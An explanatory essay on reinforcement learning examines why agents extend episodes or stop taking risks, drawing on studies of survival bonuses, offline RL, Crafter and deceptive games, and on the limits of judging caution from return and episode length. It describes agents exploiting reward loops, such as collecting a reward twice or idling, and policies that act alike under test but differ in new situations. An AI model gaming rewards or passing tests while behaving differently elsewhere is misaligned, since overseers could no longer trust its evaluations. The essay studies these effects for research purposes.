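Their smallest example has a first state, a second state and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal, where the episode ends. An imitator could instead go to the second state, step back to the first, and only then repeat the expert's route. With a fully trained discriminator, the first move earns about 0.3, the move to the goal about 0.477 and the step back close to 0, since the expert never takes it. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route returns

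0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477 ≈ 0.77

and the route with one loop returns

0.3 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.3 + 0.99³ × 0.477 ≈ 1.06

The loop yields a higher return than the expert's route because the imitator collects the reward for the first move twice. The expert's route would yield more only if the reward for the first move were less than about 2% of the reward for the move to the goal.

Kostrikov and colleagues also ran GAIL with an untrained discriminator that gave 0.5 for every step, so every step earned the same positive reward. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. Without any demonstrations, the agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Hopper's own reward includes 1 for each step upright, so a robot that stayed upright for 1,000 steps without moving forward would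 score about the same.

The bias hurts performance on tasks where speed matters. Kostrikov and colleagues had a simulated robot arm reach for a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. With the positive reward, the agent completely failed to reproduce the expert's behaviour, even with 600 demonstrations. Other reward formulas have the opposite bias. The reward log D is never positive, so it penalizes every step. A related method, AIRL, can give rewards of either sign, but an untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so its early rewards are mostly negative. As a result, it often learns to end the episode quickly instead of imitating the expert.

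Kostrikov and colleagues propose learning a reward for the absorbing state as well. The discriminator then learns whether experts tend to reach the end of an episode, so the value of ending can be high or low accordingly. With this change, the arm learned both tasks from human demonstrations. The developers of the imitation library accept that the correction removes the bias but note that the termination rule still reveals information, which every algorithm can now exploit equally.

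### The survival instinct of offline learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded episodes, without letting the agent try anything new. Because the recordings contain little information about actions that nobody took, many offline algorithms pessimistically assume a low value for whatever the data do not cover. Bootstrapping spreads this low value back to any action likely to lead outside the data. The policy therefore learns to remain in familiar situations for the long term. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) calls this effect a survival instinct.

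"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" proves that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the reward in the data without ever leaving the situations and actions that the data contain. If every recorded way of continuing an episode is good, the policy will be good even when the reward is wrong.

Hopper was one of their main tests. Its true reward is

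1 for each step upright + forward speed − 0.001 × (squared joint torques)

and an episode ends if the robot sinks too low, tilts too far or moves a joint too fast. Li and colleagues replaced the rewards in the recordings with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true reward multiplied by −1. The negated reward charges the robot for every step it stays up. They also deleted the recorded moments of falling from the data with wrong rewards, because a pessimistic policy could otherwise stay within the data by falling.

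The recordings that came from a random policy lasted only 22 steps on average. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives the following mean episode lengths for policies trained on them, over ten training runs each:

| Algorithm | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 79 | 567 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
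| PSPI | 99 | 517 | 355 | 514 | 749 |
| IQL | 109 | 15 | 137 | 13 | 12 |
| CQL | 48 | 17 | 42 | 28 | 6 |

ATAC lasted 79 steps under the true reward and 959 under the negated one, but most of that difference came from deleting the falls from the data. With the falls deleted (second column), ATAC lasted 567 steps under the true reward, and its results under zero and random rewards were within the margin of error of that figure. Only the negated reward did clearly better. A penalty of 1 per step should make falling attractive, as in the bridge task with a negative bonus, but a policy that avoids everything outside the data cannot end its episodes by falling.

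Of the algorithms tested, only ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic. IQL and CQL, which are popular with practitioners, rarely produced long episodes when trained on wrong rewards. Li and colleagues chose each algorithm's settings, including its degree of pessimism, by its score on the true task, so the policies reflected some information about the true reward.

The data matter as much as the algorithm. In HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the recordings contain no link between survival and success. Policies trained on wrong rewards there were mostly no better than the recorded behaviour. Policies trained on wrong rewards also did worse than those trained on true ones with the more varied Hopper data, where a policy could stay within the recorded behaviour in many ways, both good and bad.

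The survival instinct does not always favor long episodes. Li and colleagues ran 15 robot-arm tasks in which an episode ended when the arm reached the goal and otherwise continued to 500 steps. The algorithms treat a finished task as a state the agent can stay in forever, so finishing counts as staying within the data. With wrong rewards, ATAC and PSPI generally succeeded at least as often as direct copying, even though the long failures had collected more reward when rewards were random.

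The same mechanism could make a policy either timid or reckless on the bridge. If the recordings come from agents that never crossed, a pessimistic algorithm gives crossing a low value and the policy stays, even when the sign shows 0 and the reward includes the second coin. This is risk avoidance in the full sense, and it requires no survival bonus. If the recordings come from agents that did cross, but someone has deleted the deaths, the bridge looks safe at every hazard and the policy will cross even at 0.5. Li and colleagues' guarantees assume that the data cover what the best policy would do. Recordings without crossings don't meet that assumption at low hazards, where the best policy would cross. They caution that if the data are biased against the behaviour the user wants, even the right reward will not produce it.

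### Training for survival alone

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) compares how long a policy lasts when it is trained only to survive and when it also has a task to do, using H1622, a simulated human body with 22 muscles. If incentives to survive lengthen episodes, the policy trained only to survive might be expected to last longer.

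Milosevic and colleagues treat each breach of a physical limit as a possible death. A breach lowers the probability that the agent continues to earn reward, although the simulated body keeps moving. The survival probability is the chance that the agent is still earning reward at a randomly chosen step, which comes about 100 steps after the start on average. They prove that adding a constant κ to every reward adds exactly κ times this probability to the objective, the counterpart of the cT term above. Their task reward is 1 minus a measure of muscular effort, so it already contains a survival bonus of 1.

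One agent trained on the task reward, and an otherwise identical agent trained on a reward of 1 for every step, which removes any reason to save effort. The figures are averages over the last 5 million training steps of three runs.

| Measure | Task reward | Survival only |
|---|---|---|
| Survival probability | 0.691 | 0.683 |
| Episode length (limit 1,000) | 922 | 935 |
| Task reward | 0.822 | 0.794 |
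| Size of breaches per step | 0.082 | 0.111 |

The agent trained only to survive lasted 13 steps longer, which is within the variation between runs. It also used more effort and breached its limits by more. Breaches can grow without lowering the survival probability much, because once the chance of continuing is close to zero, further breaches barely reduce it.

Both agents had a survival bonus, so the comparison does not show that such bonuses are weak. The bonus inside the task reward probably already supplied most of the useful pressure to survive, which is the explanation Milosevic and colleagues favour. They present the comparison as a check on one model and do not claim that either policy survives as well as possible.

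The agents also could not stay safe by standing still, because one of the limits is a minimum walking speed of about 1.09 metres per second. Standing still breaches that limit and lowers the survival probability. Milosevic and colleagues note that without the walking limits, the best way to save effort would be not to walk at all.

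## Why a policy stops taking risks after an early reward

Protecting its winnings does not explain why a risk-neutral policy collects the first coin and then refuses every bridge, because the agent keeps that coin whatever it does next. The coin adds 1 to the return whether the agent stays, crosses or dies. If it were worth 100 instead, the three returns would be 110, 112 and 101.5, and the break-even hazard would still be 0.19. A bigger first coin also wouldn't affect a policy that maximises the mean of its worst 5% of outcomes, since adding 99 to every outcome adds 99 to that mean.

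Under either objective, the decision at the bridge depends on what the agent can still gain and lose. An early reward affects that decision only if it changes the possible gain or loss, or what the policy learns about them.

### When little is left to gain

Let g be the value of the second coin. With a survival bonus of 0.1 per step, an agent at the bridge gains g if it crosses safely and loses 8.5 in future bonuses if it dies. The two balance when (1 − p)g = 8.5p, so the break-even hazard is

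p* = g / (g + 8.5)

| Value of the second coin (g) | Break-even hazard |
|---|---|
| 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 |
| 0 | 0 |

A bridge with a hazard of 0.1 is worth crossing for a coin of 2 but not for a coin of 0.5. An agent that meets the most valuable coins first can therefore take risks early in an episode and decline equal risks later, with no change in its attitude to risk. At g = 0, staying is best at every hazard above 0, and staying and crossing are worth the same at a hazard of 0, so refusing a perfectly safe bridge can indicate risk avoidance only if there is something of value on the far side.

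The threshold falls as g falls only because a dead agent loses its survival bonus. Without a bonus, the formula becomes g/g, which equals 1, so the policy crosses at any hazard below 1 for a coin of any value. Once the coins are gone, the return is the same whether the agent lives or dies.

### A game in which the rewards run out

Something close to this happens in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game like a simplified Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks, sleeps and fends off zombies and skeletons. The game has 22 achievements, and each gives a reward of 1 only the first time the agent unlocks it in an episode. The agent also gains 0.1 for each health point it recovers and loses 0.1 for each one it loses. There is no survival bonus, so an agent that has unlocked everything has almost nothing left to gain and loses very little by dying.

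Park, Cho and Ahn (*CrafterDojo*, 2025) trained policies on this game for 10 billion steps each to record expert play for other models to learn from. Without a death penalty, the policy ended its episodes early, which they attribute to a lack of further achievements to unlock. With a penalty of 10 for dying, the policy survived longer and its score, which reflects how often it unlocks each achievement, rose substantially.

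Running out of rewards therefore led to short episodes. A long, quiet ending also requires that the agent lose something by dying, which the death penalty ensured here. If we ignore discounting and other future rewards, an achievement worth 1 justifies a risk of death of up to 1/11, or about 0.09, when the death penalty is 10. Once the agent has no achievements left to earn, any risk of death is too high.

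The higher score complicates the explanation that the policy had already unlocked every achievement within its reach, because living longer could not then have raised its score. Park and colleagues note that a longer life leaves time for slow achievements, such as finding diamonds or waiting for crops to ripen, so the policy without the penalty was missing rewards it could have earned.

Discounting may have contributed. With the discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value, and the trained policy typically needed 712 steps to find a diamond. A policy that dies before it can reach the slow achievements therefore loses little of the discounted reward it was trained to maximise. The experiment only compares training with and without the penalty, so it can't separate the effect of the new incentive from the effect of more practice late in the game.

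With the penalty in place, 69% of the 20,000 recorded episodes reached the time limit of 10,000 steps, and the agent did nothing in about half of all steps. Much of this idleness had a purpose. The agent was asleep in nearly half of the idle steps, and in others it was sheltering from monsters or waiting beside a stone that blocked a skeleton's arrows. In some of the rest, it may have been idle because it had no rewards left to earn. Varying the number of zombies would help distinguish this from idling for safety.

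### Early rewards that end exploration

A policy can also stop taking risks because training never found anything better. In *“Superstition” in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) studied what they call deceptive games, whose rewards lead a learner away from the best policy. In some of these games, learning to collect an early reward ends exploration too soon. They trained five agents on each game for five million frames per agent, using A2C, the algorithm that also failed the boat race.

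In the game DeceptiCoins, the agent chooses between a path with a few coins nearby and a path with more coins further away, and it can't switch after entering one. A2C found the better path on a very small level. On the largest level it took the near coins and averaged 2 points, while the best of six planning programs, which can simulate the results of their moves, averaged 4. Neither path contains any danger, so aversion to risk cannot explain the choice. The agent starts next to the near coins and collects them by chance early in training. To discover the larger reward, it would have to give up all of the reward it already knows how to get.

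In a second game, Invest, a policy can learn to avoid an immediate loss that would lead to a larger gain. The agent collects a few coins and can hand some of them to three bankers, each of whom later returns more than he took. One turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps, another 7 into 15 after 60, and the last 5 into 10 after 90. At the start of training, the agent bumped into all three bankers at random and scored fairly well. It then learned to avoid them because each visit brought an immediate loss, and its score fell. It gave up the banker with the longest delay first and the one with the shortest delay last.

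Later in training, all five agents went back to the banker with the shortest delay. After paying him, each agent ran to a far corner, waited until the banker returned, and ran back to pay him again. Reaching the corner took about as long as the money took to arrive. Bontrager and colleagues think the agents had learned that paying the banker and then touching the corner produced the reward. The agents did not learn to use the other two bankers. The investments always paid off, so the agents were avoiding a guaranteed cost with a delayed return. An observer who saw only the middle of training could easily have mistaken this for risk avoidance.

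The third example looks more like the policy that takes one coin and then stays put. In WaferThinMints, eating a mint earns 1 point, but eating a tenth kills the agent and subtracts 20 points. A waiter keeps leaving new mints around the board. The best plan is to avoid mints at first and eat up to nine near the end. The A2C agent instead rushed to a room full of mints, ate them, and then mostly stayed there and tried to avoid any more. Sometimes the waiter's mints trapped it and it had to eat one.

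Avoiding the tenth mint is sensible. The agent's mistake was filling up early, when the waiter still had many steps in which to trap it. The early reward made the rest of the episode more dangerous, and later caution could only partly reduce that danger. The agents averaged −6.21, although training on this game had not fully converged and more of it might have helped.

### Early penalties that end exploration

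A bad start can have the same effect as a good one. Suppose again that half the bridges are safe and half have a hazard of 0.5. A policy that has not yet learned to read the sign does better on average by staying, so training makes crossing less likely at every bridge. If the policy ends up crossing in only one episode in 100, it crosses a safe bridge in about one in 200, which gives it very little experience for learning that a sign showing 0 means the bridge is safe.

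In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), Mani, Mai and colleagues found this pattern in Island Navigation, a grid world from the same suite as the boat race. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water, which ends the episode with a penalty. They trained the agent with DQN, which estimates the value of each action in each state, and used four layouts so that the agent could not memorise one route. The agent received no early reward, since only reaching the goal gives one. After early penalties, its value estimates became low for safe positions as well as dangerous ones. It explored at first but soon moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the 100-step limit.

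When Mani and colleagues gave the agent its distance from the nearest water as an extra input, it learned to tell risky cells from safe ones and reached the goal. The picture of the grid already contained this information, but the original agent had not learned to use it. Its long episodes are therefore hard to defend as a sensible response to uncertainty.

A second experiment is harder to interpret. A simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom has to turn a pen to a target position without dropping it. The training algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), is designed to maximise reward while keeping the average cost per episode below a limit. Each drop adds a cost of 1, so a limit of 0.01 allows roughly one drop in 100 episodes. As the researchers lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but performed worse, and at 0.01 it did not move.

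They regard this as a local optimum caused by early penalties. That is plausible, but they do not show that the algorithm could find any policy that turns the pen and stays within the limit. If no such policy exists within its search, holding still is the correct response to a very strict requirement. Holding still may also earn some reward, because the hand is rewarded at every step for how close the pen is to its target position. And a hand that never moves gets no practice, so a policy that at first avoids turning the pen can end up unable to turn it.

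Their remedy gives better evidence that some of the timidity was unnecessary. They trained a second network to predict how many steps separate each state from a failure, and gave its predictions to the policy as an additional input. The network learned only from the agent's own experience. These are the results for CPO at the end of training, averaged over five runs, with a cost limit of 0.1 for the pen task and 1 for the driving task:

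| Measure | CPO | CPO with predicted distance to failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pen task: return | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| Pen task: failures during training | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Driving task: success rate | 9% | 47% |
| Driving task: total cost during training | 2,715 | 1,997 |

Failures decreased as performance improved. If the original policies had performed poorly because their caution was preventing failures, failures should have increased. Results varied widely between runs, particularly in the driving success rate, but Mani and colleagues found improvements in the same direction with three other algorithms.

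Resetting the network during training is another way to make a policy forget its early experiences. With DQN, resets caused many more failures and did not improve performance much. The agent had learned from the early penalties something true about water and something false about dry land, and a reset erased both.

### When past gains make a policy bolder

Some objectives make past gains matter. For a policy that maximised the expected logarithm of its return, each extra point would count for less than the one before. Its break-even hazard at the bridge would be about 0.10 with a first coin worth 1, and about 0.18 with a first coin worth 100. The larger early reward makes this policy take more risk, because dying then forfeits a smaller share of its total.

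Past gains can have a similar effect on an agent with no built-in aversion to risk if it needs them to keep going. In the model of Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, rewards add to a budget, losses reduce it, and the process ends when the budget reaches zero. Their example is an assistant whose budget is a user's accumulated satisfaction. In each round the assistant has these options:

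| Action | Possible results | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 |
| Give an extreme answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 |

With a budget of 10 and one round left, the extreme answer is the best choice. The assistant can lose only the 10 points it has, and the user bears any harm beyond that. This limit makes the assistant's average result 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 for the extreme answer, compared with 8 for the moderate one.

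With the same budget of 10, asking is better when many rounds remain. A budget of 21 would survive one bad moderate answer. Asking reaches that budget in 11 rounds, while a successful extreme answer followed by one question reaches it in 2. The slow route gives up about nine rounds of moderate answers at 7 points each, or 63 points. The fast route carries a 5% risk of losing all later points. On this rough estimate, asking is better when more than about 180 rounds remain. This fits the exact solution, in which the assistant stops choosing the extreme answer above a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 remaining rounds.

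Jarne Ornia and colleagues also prove that an agent with a large enough budget picks the action with the best average result, and that the budget it needs for this shrinks as the end of the episode approaches. (One sentence in their paper associates large budgets with risk aversion, but the proof and the example imply the opposite.) An early reward should therefore make such an agent less careful in the middle of a long task, so this result does not explain why a policy stops taking risks after a gain.

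### When past gains make a policy more careful

In ecology, Clark proposed the asset-protection principle in 1994. According to the summary in *Asset protection in juvenile salmon* (Reinhardt, 2002), an animal should become more averse to predators as it accumulates assets, but generally more willing to risk meeting them late in the feeding season. The asset is the animal's expected future reproduction, according to *Body mass and sex, but not breeding condition and season*, a study of yellow-necked mice. The meals an animal has already eaten matter only because they increase the number of offspring it can expect, which gives it more to lose.

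The bridge task shows both halves of the principle. If collecting the first coin also doubled the survival bonus, an agent that died at the bridge would lose 17 in future bonuses instead of 8.5, and the break-even hazard would fall from 0.19 to 2/19, or about 0.11. With the original bonus, moving the bridge from step 15 to step 90 would reduce the loss to 1 and raise the break-even hazard to 2/3. If the agent lost the first coin on dying, that coin would also be an asset, and if it were worth 100, the break-even hazard would be about 0.02.

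The principle has some support in animals. In *Life stage shapes condition-dependent foraging under predation risk in an electric fish*, adult sand knifefish in poorer condition took more risks under moonlight, but the researchers detected no such effect in juveniles. They had expected a difference because most adults breed in a single season and have little time to recover their condition. The comparison between age groups is less certain than the result for adults because the researchers manipulated the two groups' condition for different lengths of time.

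The budget model and the asset-protection principle make opposite predictions because a gain protects the assistant against ruin, while it increases what the fish would lose to a predator. To call a policy's retreat after an early reward rational, one would need to know which of these effects the reward has, and in the original bridge task it has neither.

### An agent designed to become risk-averse

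*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent designed to grow more careful after high rewards. Its true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a reward as low as −L is possible, where L is a large number. Steady good rewards make a disaster seem unlikely in familiar situations. In a new situation the agent can't rule one out, and it has little to gain from taking the risk because its rewards are already near the maximum.

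The arithmetic is the same as in the bridge example. Let L be 99, and suppose a new course of action will bring either 1 at every step or −99 at every step. An agent that already earns 0.95 per step could gain 0.05 or lose 99.95 per step by switching, so it should try the new course only if it puts the chance of the −99 outcome below 0.05/100, or 0.0005. An agent that earns 0.2 per step would accept a chance of up to 0.008. Past rewards matter here as evidence of what the familiar course will continue to bring.

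The agent also has mentors, which may be people or trusted policies. It hands control to one of them whenever the average reward it expects falls to −1 or below. It also does so at random, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000, so that it can learn from what the mentors try. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times and that, if L is large enough, it will never bring about an event that a short program can describe unless a mentor has done so first.

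On the bridge, such an agent might refuse to cross first even with the sign at 0. If a mentor crossed, crossing would no longer be new, and the agent could learn to do it too. The agent therefore holds back from actions because they are new, which is only a rough guide to whether they are dangerous. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that this blocks harmless new actions along with harmful ones. If all the mentors were too timid or too clumsy to cross, the agent might never collect the second coin. The work is entirely theoretical, and no computer could run the agent exactly as they define it.

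### Defensible stops and failures of learning

Stopping is defensible when it follows from the remaining gain, the hazard and the loss from failure, under an objective that someone is willing to state. A Crafter agent that has unlocked all 22 achievements and faces a death penalty has good reason to hide. An agent also has good reason to stop taking risks if it has a small budget and a long future, or if its early gains have raised its later income. Each of these agents should take risks again if the gain rises enough or the hazard falls enough. The Golden Handcuffs agent is defensible for a designer who accepts losing some harmless opportunities in return for protection against unknown dangers.

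That defence does not apply to the A2C agents that settled for the near coins or the DQN agent that paced beside its starting point, because they earned less than they could have under the reward that trained them. The same may be true of the motionless hand, depending on whether a policy exists that can turn the pen and drop it no more than once in 100 attempts.

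## Why reward and episode length cannot settle the question

A policy that stops for good reason and one that failed to learn can produce identical log entries. Gymnasium's standard recording tool stores each episode's total reward, number of steps and running time, according to the Farama Foundation's *Recording Agents* tutorial. Stable-Baselines3's *Monitor Wrapper* stores the same three figures by default and others only on request. Running time depends mostly on the computer, so only total reward and episode length are useful for comparing the policies.

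The tutorial's sample program ends an episode at either a termination or a time limit, but its printed summary doesn't show which occurred. It also counts every episode with a return above 0 as a success. In the example output, an agent that acts at random in Cart Pole lasts 23, 15, 200 and 67 steps and has a success rate of 100%, because every step earns a reward of 1. By the same rule, an agent that dies on the bridge with a return of 2.5 would count as a success.

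### The argument from untested situations

A better summary would fix the success rate, but it would not fix a deeper problem. Suppose that an evaluator has the return and length of every test episode, for as many episodes as anyone cares to run. The argument that this record cannot establish caution has three premises:

1. The evaluation records only the return and length of each test episode.
2. Two policies that act alike in every tested situation produce the same returns and lengths, apart from chance, even if they would act differently elsewhere.
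3. A claim that a policy is cautious, or safe to use somewhere new, covers situations outside the test.

If a cautious policy and a risk-avoiding policy act alike throughout the test, no statistic computed from the record can distinguish them.

The premise about identical records has a short proof, which Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives for tests of language models. It applies equally well to agents on a bridge. In its simplest form, the probability of an episode h is a product with two factors for each step i:

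P(h) = ∏ P(oᵢ | earlier steps) × π(aᵢ | earlier steps, oᵢ)

The first factor is the chance that the environment presents observation oᵢ, and the second is the chance that the policy π responds with action aᵢ. If two policies respond in the same way to everything in the test, all their factors match, so each possible episode has the same probability under both policies. Returns, lengths and averages depend only on the episodes, so they also have the same distribution. No rule for classifying the policies from these episodes can do better than a guess, and more episodes of the same kind don't help.

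Santos-Grueiro illustrates the result with a grid on which an agent has to get past deadly lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half the layouts in later use. One policy that passes the test avoids lava with or without guardrails. Another also passes, but it relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails when they are missing.

Ordinary training can produce policies that match in this way. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes several policies trained to imitate the same expert. The researchers verified that the policies behaved identically in the task, although they differed internally. Combinations of such policies could outperform single ones when conditions changed. The policies presumably disagreed under the new conditions, because combining policies that agreed would have made no difference.

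An evaluator can avoid this conclusion by making a narrower claim. The record supports "This policy earns 11 per episode on bridges with a hazard of 0.5" because that claim concerns only the test. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can detect failures and set bounds on behaviour within the range they cover. Knowing how training makes policies generalise would also avoid the conclusion, but that knowledge has to come from outside the record. Recording more about each episode helps only if the policies acted differently during the test and their scores didn't show it. If they acted alike, their recorded actions will also match, and the evaluator can distinguish them only in a new situation.

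Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, give a general definition of the problem. Let M be a score and φ a property of a policy, such as its caution. M does not identify φ if there are two policies for which

M(π₁) = M(π₂) but φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂)

One such pair is enough to show that reward and episode length cannot settle the question. A behavioural test is an additional measure, taken from what the agent does, that differs whenever φ differs. The proof above shows that no finite test can meet this standard for caution at every possible bridge. A test can meet it for caution over a stated set of hazards, which is a more useful goal.

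Cherep and colleagues also consider replacing the single score with several, but argue that policies with different strategies can still match on all of them. They concede that scores work well when they identify the property of interest, as return sometimes does.

### Four policies on the bridge

If every test episode has p = 0.5, a cautious, risk-neutral policy and one that avoids every bridge both return 11 over 100 steps, and 10 of the 11 points are survival bonus. The return in this task is always a tenth of the episode length plus the value of the coins collected, so if we already know the length, we learn from the return only that each policy collected one coin.

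Now suppose that half the episodes have p = 0.02 and half have p = 0.5. The lower hazard is well below the break-even hazard of 0.19. Crossing at 0.02 has an expected return of 13 − 10.5 × 0.02 = 12.79, and the episode lasts 100 − 85 × 0.02 = 98.3 steps on average. The cautious policy crosses only these bridges, so its averages are

(12.79 + 11) / 2 ≈ 11.9 for return, and (98.3 + 100) / 2 = 99.15 for length.

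A policy that crosses every bridge also faces the hazard of 0.5, at which crossing returns 7.75 and lasts 57.5 steps. Its average return is 10.27, and its average episode length is 77.9 steps.

Reward depends on skill as well as on which risks a policy takes. A policy could choose the same bridges as the cautious one but, for lack of skill, win the second coin after only 8.7% of the crossings it survives. At a hazard of 0.02, its survival bonus averages 9.83, the first coin adds 1 and the second coin adds 2 × 0.98 × 0.087, or about 0.17. The total is 11, the same as for staying.

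| Policy | Return, all bridges at 0.5 | Return, mixed test | Length, mixed test | Value of coins, mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids every bridge | 11 | 11 | 100 | 1 |
| Cautious | 11 | 11.9 | 99.15 | 1.98 |
| Cautious but clumsy | 11 | 11 | 99.15 | 1.09 |
| Crosses every bridge | 7.75 | 10.27 | 77.9 | 2.48 |

The avoider ranks first by episode length, and would on any mixture of bridges, because only death shortens an episode and the avoider never risks death. The cautious policy ranks first by return, but a designer who cares only about coins would choose the policy that crosses every bridge.

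The clumsy policy makes no mistake by crossing. It has so little chance of getting the second coin that its expected gain from a safe crossing is 0.17, and the formula g/(g + 8.5) gives a break-even hazard of 0.02. At that hazard, crossing and staying are worth the same to it. Its average episode length differs from the avoider's by 0.85 steps, entirely because of one death per 100 episodes. In a test with 50 bridges at each hazard, it has a 36% chance of never dying, in which case the average lengths are equal.

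Average return can hide recklessness as well as clumsiness. Suppose a skilled policy crosses every bridge at hazard 0.02 and 55% of bridges at hazard 0.5. Compared with staying, it gains 1.79 per episode at the lower hazard and loses 0.55 × 3.25, or about 1.79, at the higher one, so its average return is again 11. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves a general version of this result. One policy always has some property in one kind of situation and never in another, while a second policy has it half the time in both. Over an equal mixture of the two situations, both policies average one half, regardless of the number of episodes.

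This loss of information is easier to fix than the problem of untested situations. Individual returns contain more information than their mean, since a return of 13 means the agent crossed and a return of 2.5 means it died. Separate averages for each hazard would be enough to identify the reckless policy, if someone recorded the hazard in each episode.

### When return does help

The mixed test does separate the skilled cautious policy from the avoider. Over 100 episodes, the standard error of the cautious policy's average return is about 0.14, much smaller than the difference of 0.9. Because an avoider can never return more than 11 in this task, any higher average shows that a policy crosses some bridges.

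A low return is harder to interpret. It is evidence of refusal only if the test contains risks worth taking and the evaluator knows the policy could profit from them. Suppose both conditions hold, and a skilled policy averages a return of 11 over exactly 100 steps in a long mixed test. It must have declined the bridges with a hazard of 0.02, but it could still be the risk-averse policy, which crosses only when the hazard is below 0.0095.

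A bridge with p = 0 would settle that doubt, but only through the return, since both policies' episodes would last 100 steps.

Cherep and colleagues argue that rewards used for learning don't by themselves show how a policy will generalise. They are responding to the view that a well-designed reward is enough to produce intelligent behaviour, but their point also applies to the related objection that nothing more can be asked of a policy with the highest possible return. The bridge task supports their argument, since the avoider already earns the highest possible expected return at p = 0.5.

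### A fear signal on a sidewalk

Researchers sometimes read longer episodes as safer behaviour. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to give an agent something like a learned fear of danger. They used Sidewalk, a simulated street scene in which the agent sees only what is in front of it and can turn left or right or move forward. Its task is to walk along the pavement to an object without stepping into the street.

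According to the Farama Foundation's *Sidewalk* page, reaching the object pays

1 − 0.2 × (steps taken / step limit)

so any arrival pays at least 0.8. Stepping into the street ends the episode and pays nothing. Running out of time also pays nothing, as the Farama Foundation's *Design and Customization* page explains. With the limit of 150 steps in this experiment, an episode can end in these ways:

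| What ends the episode | Task reward | Length |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches the object | 0.8 to 1 | Up to 150 |
| The agent steps into the street | 0 | Up to 150 |
| Time runs out | 0 | 150 |

A 20-step episode may therefore have ended in success or death. If an agent's mean length rises, it may be dying less often or reaching the object less often. For a single episode, the reward and length together nearly always reveal the ending, since an episode that ends before step 150 with a reward of 0 must have ended with a death in the street. Separate averages of reward and length don't show which rewards went with which lengths.

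To build the fear signal, Sanchez and colleagues collected 38 dangerous three-step sequences, in which an agent approached the street, and 38 in which it moved in other directions. They trained a neural network with an external memory to recognise the dangerous sequences. They then trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the network's confidence that the agent was repeating a dangerous sequence exceeded a threshold. A loose resemblance triggered the penalty at a threshold of 0.25, but only a close match did at 0.95.

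For comparison, they trained agents with no fear signal and agents with an earlier version of it that judged single images and had no threshold. These are averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes each:

| Agent | Episode length | Task reward | Total fear penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear signal | 115.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier version, single images | 60.8 | 0.000 | −29.6 |
| Threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | 0.001 | −6.2 |
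| Threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | 0.000 | −3.6 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | 0.001 | −9.5 |

The earlier version penalised the agent at every step, so its best strategy was to end the episode quickly, as on the bridge when the survival bonus is negative. With the new signal, agents at the two lower thresholds lasted longer than agents with no signal.

Sanchez and colleagues expected the threshold of 0.25 to give the longest episodes and the fewest arrivals at the object, but episodes were longer at 0.60. Their explanation is that the agents at 0.25 consistently found the object, which shortened their episodes, while the agents at 0.60 found it only for a few episodes.

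The mean reward is too low for successful arrivals to explain the shorter episodes. Each arrival gives a reward between 0.8 and 1, so a mean of 0.001 implies one arrival in every 800 to 1,000 episodes, or five or six in all 5,000. Even if each arrival saved the full 150 steps, the mean length would fall by less than 0.2 steps, or about 0.3 if 0.001 was rounded down. The observed difference is 6.7 steps, which is smaller than the reported variation of about 9 to 11 steps and so may be due to chance.

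Sanchez and colleagues describe the deduction for steps taken without mentioning the factor of 0.2, so the exact reward is uncertain. Without that factor, the reward for a late arrival would be much less than 0.8, and more arrivals could produce the same mean reward. But late arrivals shorten episodes by only a few steps, so the effect on mean length would still be about 0.2 steps at most.

### Whether the longer-lived agents were safer

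Since the agents almost never reached the object, nearly every episode that ended early must have ended in the street. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that a lower threshold kept the agent safer but significantly limited what it could do. The episode lengths support their conclusion in one narrow sense, because the agents with thresholds of 0.25 and 0.60 lost fewer steps to death than the agents without a fear signal.

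The mean episode lengths do not show how often the agents died. A mean of 135.4 could come from agents that died at once in about 10% of episodes and otherwise reached the limit, or from agents that died in every episode at around step 135. For the agents without a fear signal, the death rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 100%. Sanchez and colleagues do not report how the episodes ended, so it is unclear which group died more often.

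The episode lengths also do not show that the agents judged danger well. An agent that only turned on the spot would never enter the street, so it would last 150 steps in every episode, longer than any of the trained agents, but its task reward would be 0.

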